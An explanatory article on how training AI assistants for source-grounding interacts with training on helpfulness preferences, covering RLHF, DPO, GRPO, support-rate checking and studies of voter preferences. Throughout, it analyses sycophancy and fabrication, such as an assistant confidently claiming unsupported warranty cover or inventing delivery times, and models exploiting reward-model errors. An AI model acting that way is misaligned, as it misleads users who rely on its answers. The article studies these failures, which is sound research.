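# Grounding in Sources versus Helpfulness Preferences in the Training of AI Assistants

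## The two aims of training and how each is scored

An AI assistant is a language model, a program that writes text piece by piece, which its developer has trained further to respond to people's requests. Many assistants now answer from documents, such as pages that a search returns, a company's manuals, or a file that the user uploads. Fetching passages from these documents and placing them in the model's prompt before it answers is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Developers want the answers to stay within what the documents support, and they also want people to find them useful. Each aim has its own training data and scoring method. Researchers disagree about how much the two aims conflict.

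The two aims can favor different answers. For example, a customer uploads a phone warranty that covers the battery for 12 months and contains nothing about water damage. The customer asks, "It covers water damage, doesn't it?" An assistant could confidently say yes, reply that the warranty doesn't settle the question, or copy out the sentence about the battery.

### Faithfulness, factuality and preference

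An answer has *faithfulness*, or grounding, when the supplied or retrieved sources support everything in it, whether or not those sources are true. *Factuality* is truth about the world, whatever the sources contain. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the difference formally. Take an answer made up of claims $c$ and a reference text $R$, and write $R \models c$ when the text gives sufficient evidence for the claim. Then a checker should flag the answer

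- for unfaithfulness, if for some claim $R \not\models c$;
- for factual error, if for some claim $R \models \neg c$, or if $c$ is a specific claim and is false.

An answer can be unfaithful to its source without contradicting it. Suppose a warranty has no terms that include or exclude water damage, and an assistant confidently says that water damage is covered. The answer doesn't contradict the warranty, but it is unfaithful because nothing in the warranty supports it.

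Suppose the manufacturer has replaced the uploaded warranty with a new one, which covers the battery for 24 months and also covers water damage. An assistant that reads the old file and answers "12 months" is faithful to its source but wrong. If it also says that water damage is covered, that answer is correct but unfaithful, because nothing in the old file supports it. Incomplete retrieval can also lead to a faithful but incorrect answer. If the warranty did have a clause on water damage but the search step returned only the battery page, "I can't find anything on water damage" would fit the evidence the model had but fail to answer the customer's question. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question-answering agents for businesses, scores correctness and faithfulness separately, so it can rate such an answer as faithful but incorrect.

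Researchers often use "hallucination" for both unfaithfulness to a source and factual error, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field whose categories still overlap. This confusion affects measured error rates. Valjakka and colleagues had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness, then asked language models to label the same answers. When the prompt described faithfulness to the short reference answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of the roughly 499 answers that the person had marked correct. When the prompt described factual correctness, it flagged 76. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, flagging 84 under the first prompt and 54 under the second. Most of the extra flags were for true details missing from the short reference. Penalising those details is a mistake in a quiz, but may be what a developer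 wants when an assistant answers questions about a warranty.

*Helpfulness preference* is the tendency of raters, users or reward models to rate one answer as more useful than another. It depends on them as much as on the answer, and they may not have opened the document. The appeal column below is therefore a guess about what a typical customer would prefer.

| Answer | Faithfulness to the warranty | Likely appeal |
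|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it covers water damage." | Unfaithful: no line supports it | High, at least until the customer files a claim |
| "The warranty doesn't mention water damage, so it doesn't settle whether you have cover." | Faithful | Middling: useful before a purchase or a repair, disappointing to someone who hoped for a yes |
| "The warranty covers the battery for 12 months." | Faithful, word for word | Low: it does not address the question |

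The confident yes is also a case of *sycophancy*, which means giving a user's stated belief or framing more weight than its evidence deserves. The customer's "doesn't it?" expresses a hope but provides no evidence. The second answer is an *abstention*, which means the assistant declines to answer or states that the sources do not settle the question. If the customer then pasted in a page with a water-damage clause and the assistant changed its answer to yes, that would be *in-context updating*, which means revising an answer based on information in the prompt. If the assistant changed its answer to yes only because the customer insisted, that would be sycophancy.

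If answers were scored on faithfulness alone, the copied battery sentence would get a perfect score, even though it doesn't address the request. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of answers to questions about long documents, uses a separate check to disqualify such answers. Its successor within *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) counts them as inaccurate. A score that is nominally about grounding therefore also measures helpfulness to a small degree.

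### How the training runs

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict text from a vast corpus. The classic account of the next steps is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The first step was *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. About 40 contractors wrote the examples, and the training set had some 13,000 prompts. SFT gives the model answers to copy but doesn't compare better answers with worse ones.

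The comparisons enter through a *reward model*, a second model that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. For each prompt, Ouyang and colleagues showed a contractor between four and nine answers to rank. A ranking of $K$ answers yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine answers give 36. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

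where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ the score and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is then a prediction about people: a gap of 2 means that a rater should pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. If raters prefer the confident yes, the reward model learns to prefer it as well.

*Preference training* is any training that moves the assistant towards preferred answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is

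$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The second term is the *KL penalty*, which penalizes the trained model for moving away from that copy. It averages $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the trained model's own answers, so it is zero when both models give answers the same probabilities and grows as the trained model produces more answers that the copy would rarely give. Ouyang and colleagues added it because a model optimized too hard against a reward model ends up exploiting the reward model's errors.

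The number $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. At the exact optimum, each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. If the confident yes scores one point more than the honest abstention, a $\beta$ of 0.5 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 7, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 by about 22,000. The penalty is unrelated to the documents and preserves the starting model's habits, good or bad.

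*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. It trains directly on pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, with the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right).$$

DPO uses the same loss as the reward model, except that an answer's score is how much more likely training has made it. What the model learns depends on who labels the pairs. DPO trains it toward grounding if the labelers prefer the abstention to the confident yes, and toward sycophancy if they prefer the reverse.

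A more recent training stage uses a reward computed by a program instead of by a model of people's choices. In mathematics the program compares the final result with a known solution, and in coding it runs tests. For factual answers it needs evidence to check against. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) retrieves web passages and uses a second model to check whether they contradict the answer; the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. This check suits factuality, but if it were applied to the warranty alone, the confident yes would pass, because the warranty doesn't address the question and so doesn't contradict the answer. A reward for faithfulness must therefore depend on whether the source supports the answer.

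The usual algorithm for this stage is *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. Older algorithms need an extra network, often as large as the assistant itself, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO takes the group's average as the estimate. Answer $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_n)}.$$

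Suppose the group consists of the three warranty answers, and each gets a reward of 1 if it is fully supported and 0 otherwise. The rewards are 0, 1 and 1, with a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The confident yes gets an advantage of −1.41 and becomes less likely. The abstention and the copied battery sentence each get +0.71, so the model doesn't learn from this reward which of them the customer could use. Some versions, including the one in the Meta study *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.67, +0.33 and +0.33.

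### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most work on grounding reports a *support rate*, the share of an answer's claims or sentences that a checker finds supported by the evidence, because an all-or-nothing verdict is crude for a long answer. The procedure has hardly changed since FActScore, a 2023 metric for machine-written biographies. A language model splits the answer into small claims that can each be true or false on their own. A search step fetches evidence for each claim from the supplied documents or the web. Another call to a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. With $F$ supported claims out of $T$, the support rate is $F/T$.

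The answer "Yes, it covers water damage, and it covers the battery for 12 months" makes two claims. The warranty supports only the one about the battery, so the answer scores 50%. Adding two more supported claims about the battery would raise the score to 75% without removing the unsupported claim about water damage, which suggests a problem with using this score as a training reward.

The procedure is slow. VeriScore, a successor to FActScore, took about two minutes per answer until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel, which cut the time to under five seconds and made it fast enough for reinforcement learning. Earlier work used tests that needed less computation. *Dancing in Chains* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) checked whether a short answer appeared word for word in the passages, and for longer answers used a small model trained to judge whether one sentence implies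 another.

All of these methods need a rule about how much background knowledge the checker may use, and there is no agreed one. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives its model judge a strict instruction: pass a sentence only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every claim in it, and fail it when in doubt. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the rule matters. A news story reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers will see this as a paraphrase if they know that Masters champions receive a green jacket, and as an addition if they don't. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 sentences from summaries and found that about 9% were supported only with the help of outside knowledge. Outright unfaithful sentences made up about 6%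 even for strong models such as GPT-5. The choice of rule can therefore change a support rate by more than the error the rate is supposed to measure.

A yes-or-no verdict also loses detail. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citations in AI search, instead uses a five-level scale to catch claims that come from the source but leave out a crucial qualifier. If the warranty covered the battery only against manufacturing defects, "it covers the battery" might well pass a yes-or-no test.

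### Votes and judges

Researchers measure helpfulness by asking people to choose between answers, because there is no document to check it against. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, an early Anthropic paper, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) showed contractors two answers at a time and asked them to pick the more helpful and honest one. They used about 6,000 of these choices to calculate Elo scores, the rating system used in chess, in which a model with a 100-point lead is expected to be preferred 64% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also used raters' preferences as their main measure, and their raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the model it was trained from, 85% of the time.

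The person who votes is usually not the user and is often in a hurry. In Askell and colleagues' tests, the models' Elo scores rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then barely changed at 52 billion. The researchers did not believe that the two largest models were equally good, and blamed the result on the raters' light training and incentive to finish quickly. A hurried rater can see at a glance that the confident yes is clear and friendly, but has to read the whole warranty to learn that it is baseless.

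Model judges are cheaper and now do much of this work. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a rating and a short explanation. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues have a model compare each new answer with one from the model that training started from, and report how often it prefers the new answer. The best-known flaw of such judges is that they favour their own outputs. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* tested seven judging prompts against 402 human-labelled answers and, because of this flaw, averages the grounding scores from three different model judges. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's bias towards its own outputs, but not the effect of a preference that all three share.

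### Where "alignment tax" came from

With a score for each aim, researchers can measure how much a gain on one lowers the other. The usual name for such a loss is *alignment tax*, a term older than the debate about grounding. The earliest use Wiktionary records is in a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap in competence between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and the AI one could have without that requirement.

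Researchers soon began measuring the alignment tax. Askell and colleagues gave their models a long prompt of example conversations to make them helpful, honest and harmless, then tested them on Python programming. The small models got worse but the two largest improved, so the paper uses the term "taxes/bonuses". Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF itself lowered scores on SQuAD, DROP, HellaSwag and French-to-English translation. Raising the KL penalty did not fully reverse the losses. Mixing ordinary text prediction back into the training reversed most of them, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

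SQuAD and DROP are reading tests, in which the model must answer from a passage it has just received. The losses that made the phrase "alignment tax" familiar were therefore partly losses in a skill close to grounding. But the same paper also reports that on tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain nothing beyond the input, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So from the start, whether preference training helped or harmed the use of documents depended on the test.

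Jan Leike, another InstructGPT researcher, later distinguished this loss of performance from the money and time spent on alignment work. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* he defines a performance tax as a drop in score on some capability, and notes that it can be negative. The debate over grounding uses "alignment tax" in this sense, to mean a loss in one ability caused by training a model towards another desired behaviour. The loss can be in helpfulness, when a model is trained for faithfulness, or in faithfulness, when it is trained on preferences.

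*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) reports an early measurement of the first kind. The researchers trained a model to abstain when it lacked the knowledge to answer, then had two model judges rate its helpfulness out of ten. After the training, one judge's average went from 5.56 to 5.54 and the other's from 8.62 to 8.61. The test requests were for tasks such as creative writing and general conversation, so the result rules out broad damage to helpfulness but doesn't show how people feel about the abstentions. A drop in helpfulness in one experiment, whatever its size, would not by itself prove that the two aims conflict in principle, because the model may not have been on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models for which one aim cannot improve without loss on the other.

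## Three views of whether the aims conflict

Some researchers think people's preferences favour unsupported answers, and that training on those preferences makes the problem worse. Others blame poor training data and badly specified rewards, which developers could fix. A more recent argument is that the problem lies in how a model weighs the user's words, the documents and its own beliefs, and that "approval against truth" misdescribes it.

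### A conflict built into preferences

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that fabrication is a structural result of preference training. For example, a chatbot with no access to shipping records might tell a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. Raters choose the answer that seems more helpful, complete and polished, and they mark down "I don't know". The reward model learns those choices. Its score doesn't depend on whether the assistant had evidence, so the assistant learns to sound knowledgeable whether or not it has any.

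DeVilling borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter is indifferent to it. An assistant can be indifferent to truth in this sense without having any intentions, because the reward used to train it does not depend on whether its statements are true.

Better calibration would not solve this problem. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, users can't tell which ones to doubt. DeVilling therefore proposes rewarding answers whose wording is as confident as their evidence warrants, and expresses this as a ratio:

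$$\Phi=\frac{E[\text{confidence}]}{E[\text{evidence support}]}.$$

The goal is a ratio near 1, and the confident "yes" about water damage would score far above that. DeVilling offers the ratio as a principle because there is no settled way to measure the denominator.

The essay is conceptual and has no new data. Its claim that truth has no effect on the reward is also too strong, because raters do catch some falsehoods. InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks such as summarisation. But the argument can still work if raters only slightly prefer the confident answer, because training can magnify that preference.

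### How training magnifies a slight preference

Suppose raters compare the confident yes with the honest abstention and pick the yes 60% of the time. Under the logistic formula for reward models, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is

$$r_{\text{yes}}-r_{\text{abstain}}=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41.$$

The next stage maximises reward minus the KL penalty. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each answer's probability $\pi(y)$ is zero once a multiplier $\lambda$ keeps the probabilities summing to 1:

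$$r(y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-\beta-\lambda=0.$$

Since $\beta$ and $\lambda$ are the same for every answer, $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. Dividing the result for the yes by the result for the abstention gives the odds after training:

$$\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{abstain})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})}\times 1.5^{1/\beta}.$$

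The table applies this formula to two models, one that starts by giving the confident yes 50% of the time and one that starts at 10%.

| $\beta$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of confident yes, from 50% | Share of confident yes, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | about 58 | 98% | 86% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that, with two answers and even starting odds, the trained model reproduces the raters' split when $\beta$, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. At $\beta=0.1$, a 60–40 split among raters leads the model to give the majority's answer almost every time. With no KL penalty, the model would always give an answer that 51% of raters prefer. A more accurate reward model would not help, because the distortion remains even when the reward represents people's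 preferences perfectly.

But the calculation is symmetric, so if 60% of raters picked the abstention, the same training would favour it by 58 to 1. The case for a built-in conflict therefore depends on what people choose. The formula also describes an exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis to all the answers a model might give. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if an answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed, and 0 otherwise. In the notation used here, optimal training changes the rate of such answers by

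$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

Sycophancy grows when endorsing answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than correcting ones. When $\beta$ is small, a few endorsing answers with extremely high scores can be enough. When $\beta$ is large, the outcome depends on the average scores, which reflect how strongly raters prefer each answer as well as how often. Suppose an endorsing answer wins nine of ten comparisons with 60% of the vote each and gets 1% in the tenth. Its average log-odds are slightly negative, so the reward favours correction despite the nine wins.

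Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour answers that agree with a mistaken user. For each of many questions where the user pushed towards a mistake, the models scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the answers that agreed had the higher average score. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Shapira and colleagues attribute the bias towards agreement to the preferences themselves rather than to a failure in modelling them. They conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, since people who share a misconception may prefer answers that repeat it.

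However, part of the magnification may come from the training objective. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers long after the model has learned to tell them apart. According to *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), this pressure and people's preference for assertive answers together raise the model's confidence in wrong answers to 95% or more. Capping the gap removed up to 35% of these confident errors without harming reasoning, but the preference for assertive answers remained.

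If preferences cause the loss of faithfulness, the loss should appear mainly when preference training begins. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports such a pattern. Its measure of lost faithfulness was at most 6 percentage points in SFT models without explicit safety tuning, and consistently larger in models trained with RLHF or DPO.

### A learner that confuses fluency with truth

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that biased approval is only half of the explanation, and that the other half is the learner's mistaken beliefs about what wins approval. In the paper's formal model, an agent chooses between a truthful answer, which wins approval with probability $p_T$, and a fluent but false one, which wins it with probability $p_F$. An agent that tracked the two rates separately would settle on the answer with the higher rate.

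Their agent has only one parameter, $\theta$. It assumes that fluent answers win approval with probability $\theta$ and truthful ones with probability $1-\theta$, so it can't represent a world in which people like both. If it gives the fluent answer a share $s$ of the time, the belief that best fits its experience is

$$\theta^*=s\,p_F+(1-s)(1-p_T),$$

and it prefers the fluent answer whenever $\theta^*$ is above 0.5.

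Suppose $p_T$ is 0.8 and $p_F$ is 0.7. An agent that always gives fluent answers sees 70% approval, concludes that fluency pays and carries on. An agent that always tells the truth arrives at $\theta^*=0.2$ and also carries on. The tipping point is $s=0.6$, so an agent that starts out fluent and false more than 60% of the time gets stuck there, even though people like the truth better. If both rates are below 0.5, each habit disappoints and the agent switches back and forth. Truth is the only stable outcome when

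$$p_T>0.5>p_F.$$

On this model, people must reward truth more than fluency and also disapprove of fluent falsehoods more than half the time. The same mathematics applies to sycophancy, with agreement in place of fluency.

Xu and colleagues tested the sycophancy version on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model responded to users' factual errors 50 times in a row, with its ten most recent choices and rewards in the prompt. The models reliably settled on honesty only under the conditions predicted by the theory. When honest and sycophantic answers both usually earned approval, some runs stayed sycophantic.

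The experiment never changed the models' weights, so it shows how they react to a record of rewards, not what RLHF does to them. The theory's conclusion also depends mostly on the single parameter. GRPO compares the rewards of different answers to the same prompt, so an answer with 80% approval should beat one with 70%. It isn't clear what in such training would correspond to the agent's confusion.

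### Faults in the data and the reward

Wu and colleagues instead trace the trade-off to the training data, because commonly used datasets mix tasks with different goals. In their experiments, answers in the conversational data averaged 305 tokens (words or pieces of words), while answers in one set of questions about passages averaged six. They had also removed conversational examples labelled as having a supplied text. A model trained on these conversations gets practice in writing long answers but little in staying within a document. When they retrained a model on its own best answers, selected for both aims, it became more faithful and kept its ability to follow instructions.

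This explanation relies on the idea of a Pareto frontier. Let $f_1(\theta)$ be a model's loss on faithfulness and $f_2(\theta)$ its loss on helpfulness, with lower values better. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition. A model $\theta$ *dominates* $\theta'$ if it is at least as good on every aim and strictly better on at least one. A model that no other model dominates is Pareto optimal and lies on the frontier. For any model inside the frontier, there is another that does better on one aim without doing worse on the other, and often one that does better on both.

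In the warranty example, a model can become more helpful without losing grounding, up to a point. Switching from the copied sentence about the battery to the abstention makes the answer more useful and keeps it just as faithful. The model can improve the answer further by advising the customer to ask the manufacturer before paying for a repair. Only a move from there to the confident yes would trade grounding for appeal.

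Training can miss such gains when it adds the two losses. A loss's gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a small step $d$ changes the loss by about $g\cdot d$. Take a model with two adjustable numbers, a faithfulness gradient of $(1,0)$ and a helpfulness gradient of $(-2,1)$. Weighting the losses equally gives a step in the direction $(0.5,-0.5)$, which raises the faithfulness loss by 0.5 and lowers the helpfulness loss by 1.5. This trade-off is avoidable, because a step in the direction $(-0.1,-1)$ lowers the faithfulness loss by 0.1 and the helpfulness loss by 0.8.

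When a model is trained for two aims, a small step can improve both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one gradient is zero. Chen and colleagues call a model with no such step *Pareto critical*, and their method searches for better compromises during training. They still count faithfulness among the aims that often compete. If people prefer the confident yes to every faithful answer, some trade-off remains even at the Pareto frontier, where neither aim can be improved without worsening the other.

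*Conflict-Aware Adaptive Alignment for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, which proposes a training method that adapts to each example, reports that truthfulness and helpfulness agree on most examples and conflict only in a small subset. *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency* (2026) also treats conflict as a property of individual examples, and improves helpfulness and harmlessness together by selecting examples on which the two agree. If grounding and helpfulness also conflict on only a few examples, developers could find those examples instead of accepting a general trade-off between the two aims.

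Even so, a small subset may contain the cases that matter most. A general training set has many requests for recipes or poems, where grounding rarely comes up, while a warranty help desk hears from many customers who hope the answer is yes. The 30–40% of prompts on which reward models favoured agreement were also a minority, but they came from questions where the user was already pushing towards a mistake.

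Badly specified rewards are easier to identify when a program checks the answers. Shapira and colleagues regard a checker that scores wrong answers above right ones as a specification failure, because a correct checker would tell them apart. Researchers who blame data and rewards extend this diagnosis to assistants, arguing that a reward that ignores the documents poorly measures what users need. This is persuasive in the case of a customer who will rely on the warranty, but it changes the question from what people choose to what serves them.

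Improving a model on both grounding and helpfulness would show only that the starting model had room to improve on both at once. The aims could still conflict after that. If good methods repeatedly failed to improve both, that would be better evidence of a real conflict than a single trade-off, especially if they failed on examples where people prefer an unsupported answer.

### How a model weighs what it reads

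Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, object to describing factual sycophancy as a choice of approval over truth. Shapira also led the earlier work on how RLHF amplifies sycophancy. In the newer account, an assistant answering from documents gets information from its training, the documents and the user's assertions. It should revise its answer when the prompt supplies good evidence, and sycophancy is a failure of this in-context updating.

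A revision is good if the evidence available at the time supports it, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong. A model updates reasonably when it accepts a credible but mistaken manual, but not when it accepts a customer's guess that happens to be right.

Bayes' rule gives an idealised picture, although Shapira, Cheng and Orgad don't claim that models follow it. The rule multiplies the odds of a claim by a factor that reflects the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 9 that a warranty covers water damage. A user's question, "It covers water damage, doesn't it?", is weak evidence and might justify a factor of 1.2, which would raise the probability from 10% to 12%. A sycophantic model might apply a factor of 20 and reach 69%. A newly supplied warranty page might justify a factor of 100, which would raise the probability from 10% to 92%.

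Suppose a developer reduces sycophancy by making the model respond less to everything in the prompt, replacing each factor with its square root. The customer's assertion now moves the model only to 33%, so it no longer answers yes. But the warranty page moves it only to 53%, so it barely accepts a clear statement in the document. A test of sycophancy alone would count this change as a success.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments suggest that real models have this problem. Claims attributed to reliable sources influenced models more than the user's own claims, and hiding the answer from the user made little difference. When the researchers disabled a small set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources. Separating the two behaviours in training remains an open goal, but the researchers think it could improve both.

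This account is compatible with the claim that preference training makes models more sycophantic, since raters' choices could be why users' assertions carry too much weight. The accounts differ on the remedy, however. Penalising agreement may make a model stubborn unless training also teaches it to recognise good evidence.

The evidence-weighing account also explains fewer cases. It fits those where someone makes a claim, but not the one where a customer only asks when a package will arrive and the chatbot invents an answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also did not find consistent evidence that the same mechanism produces excessive praise or emotional validation, so a desire for approval may still describe those behaviours well.

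The table sets out what each view implies for the disputed questions.

| Disputed question | Conflict built into preferences | Faults in data and rewards | Poor weighing of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do people reward? | Fluency, confidence and agreement, even without support | Usually answers that are also well grounded, with a minority of exceptions | Approval matters less than how well supported a claim appears |
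| What does training for one aim cost the other? | A persistent cost that grows with stronger preference training | An avoidable cost, until the model reaches the frontier | Training against deference to users can weaken the use of documents |
| What happens when the user contradicts the documents? | The model leans towards the user | The result depends on how training handled such cases | The model leans towards the claim that looks better supported |
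| How well can joint training work? | Poorly, unless it corrects for people's preferences | Well, if it targets the examples where the aims clash | Well only if the model learns to tell strong evidence from weak |

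## What people reward in an answer, and whether it serves them

If people's preferences pull assistants away from their sources, the votes people cast should show it. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on assistants that search the web and cite what they find. For seven weeks in spring 2025, visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models side by side, and could vote for the answer they preferred. The data cover 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, from users in 136 countries.

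### Votes for length and citations

To find out which features went with winning, Miroyan and colleagues fitted the Bradley-Terry model with a strength $s$ for each assistant, and added the difference $\Delta f$ between the two answers in some feature, such as length:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})}=s_A-s_B+w\,\Delta f.$$

The differences are on a normalised scale. A length coefficient $w$ of 0.334 means that a one-unit lead in length multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.334}$, or about 1.4. If the two assistants are otherwise equal, an answer with that lead wins 58% of the votes.

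| Feature in which one answer leads by one unit | Coefficient | Share of votes in an otherwise even contest |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, in requests for a single fact | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to their claims | 0.273 | 57% |
| Citations that contradict their claims | No significant effect | – |

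The figures on whether citations support their claims come from a smaller sample, because checking a citation means reading the cited page. Miroyan and colleagues took about 100 conversations for each of eight kinds of request, roughly 800 in total, and collected more than 20,000 cited pages for 780 of those conversations. A Gemini model labelled each page as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to the claim it was cited for, and people checked some of the labels.

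Suppose an assistant says a warranty covers water damage but links to the warranty's page about the battery. In these votes, irrelevant citations like that were associated with almost the same advantage as citations that supported the claim. Voters also didn't reliably penalize citations that contradicted the claim.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also be more thorough, and voters may have liked them for that reason. The "irrelevant" label is also a little uncertain. The cases the researchers examined included invented connections and loosely related pages, but also claims inferred from the source that departed from it slightly. Some readers would accept such an inference, as with the golfer's green jacket.

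Other votes in the same project suggest that people do value answers based on research. A Gemini model that the team entered without web access lost to assistants with search by 126 votes to 90, with 99 ties. The team also compared the model with and without search on a general chat site, with inline citations turned off. Neither version clearly won overall, but people preferred the one with search when they asked for a fact. Since they couldn't see citations, something in the text must have appealed to them, perhaps its more exact dates and figures.

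### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, found different preferences among scientists. They analysed votes on answers to scientific questions from two existing datasets, SciArena and ResearchQA, in which voters had access to the cited sources. They estimated how much raising each feature by one standard deviation changes an answer's chance of winning when the other features stay fixed.

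| | Search Arena | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Visitors to a public website | 102 researchers | 31 annotators with PhD-level training |
| Votes analysed | 12,652 | 12,249 | 169 |
| Access to sources | Clickable citations | Yes | Yes |
| More citations | Preferred | −3.5 points | −6.5 points |
| More diverse citations | Not measured | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |
| Longer answer | Preferred | No significant effect | +21.4 points |

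Diversity here means how evenly an answer spreads its citations over its sources. If a share $p_i$ of the citations goes to source $i$, the diversity is

$$-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i.$$

Four citations to four different papers score 2 for diversity, and so do eight citations to the same four papers, two for each. Extra citations are therefore often repeats when diversity stays fixed, and the researchers may have disliked repetition rather than additional evidence.

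This may account for part of the disagreement with Search Arena, where an answer that cites more sources gains in both count and variety. If both rise by one standard deviation, the two effects add up to roughly +5.2 points in ResearchQA and −1.7 in SciArena. By this estimate, only SciArena's voters disagree with the public. Hou and colleagues also hold length fixed, while the Search Arena estimate for citations appears not to, so some of the public's preference for citations may be a preference for long answers.

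Search Arena's users could also click on citations, so access to the sources doesn't distinguish the groups. The researchers may have opened more of them, but neither analysis measures this. ResearchQA's annotators took 10.1 points off answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list. That shows care, but a reader can spot the mismatch without opening the papers.

The type of question doesn't explain the difference well either. In Search Arena, the preference for citations was strongest when people asked for an analysis, which is the closest match to a question about scientific literature, and it was not significant for practical guidance such as fixing a software bug. If demanding questions made people want fewer citations, the effect for analysis should have been weak. The content of a claim does affect how much people want a citation. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning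 Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, asked 402 people which of two Wikipedia sentences needed a citation more. People chose medical statements more often than not when they were paired with any other category, and 76% of the time when they were paired with vaguely worded statements. But this doesn't explain why the preference for citations would reverse.

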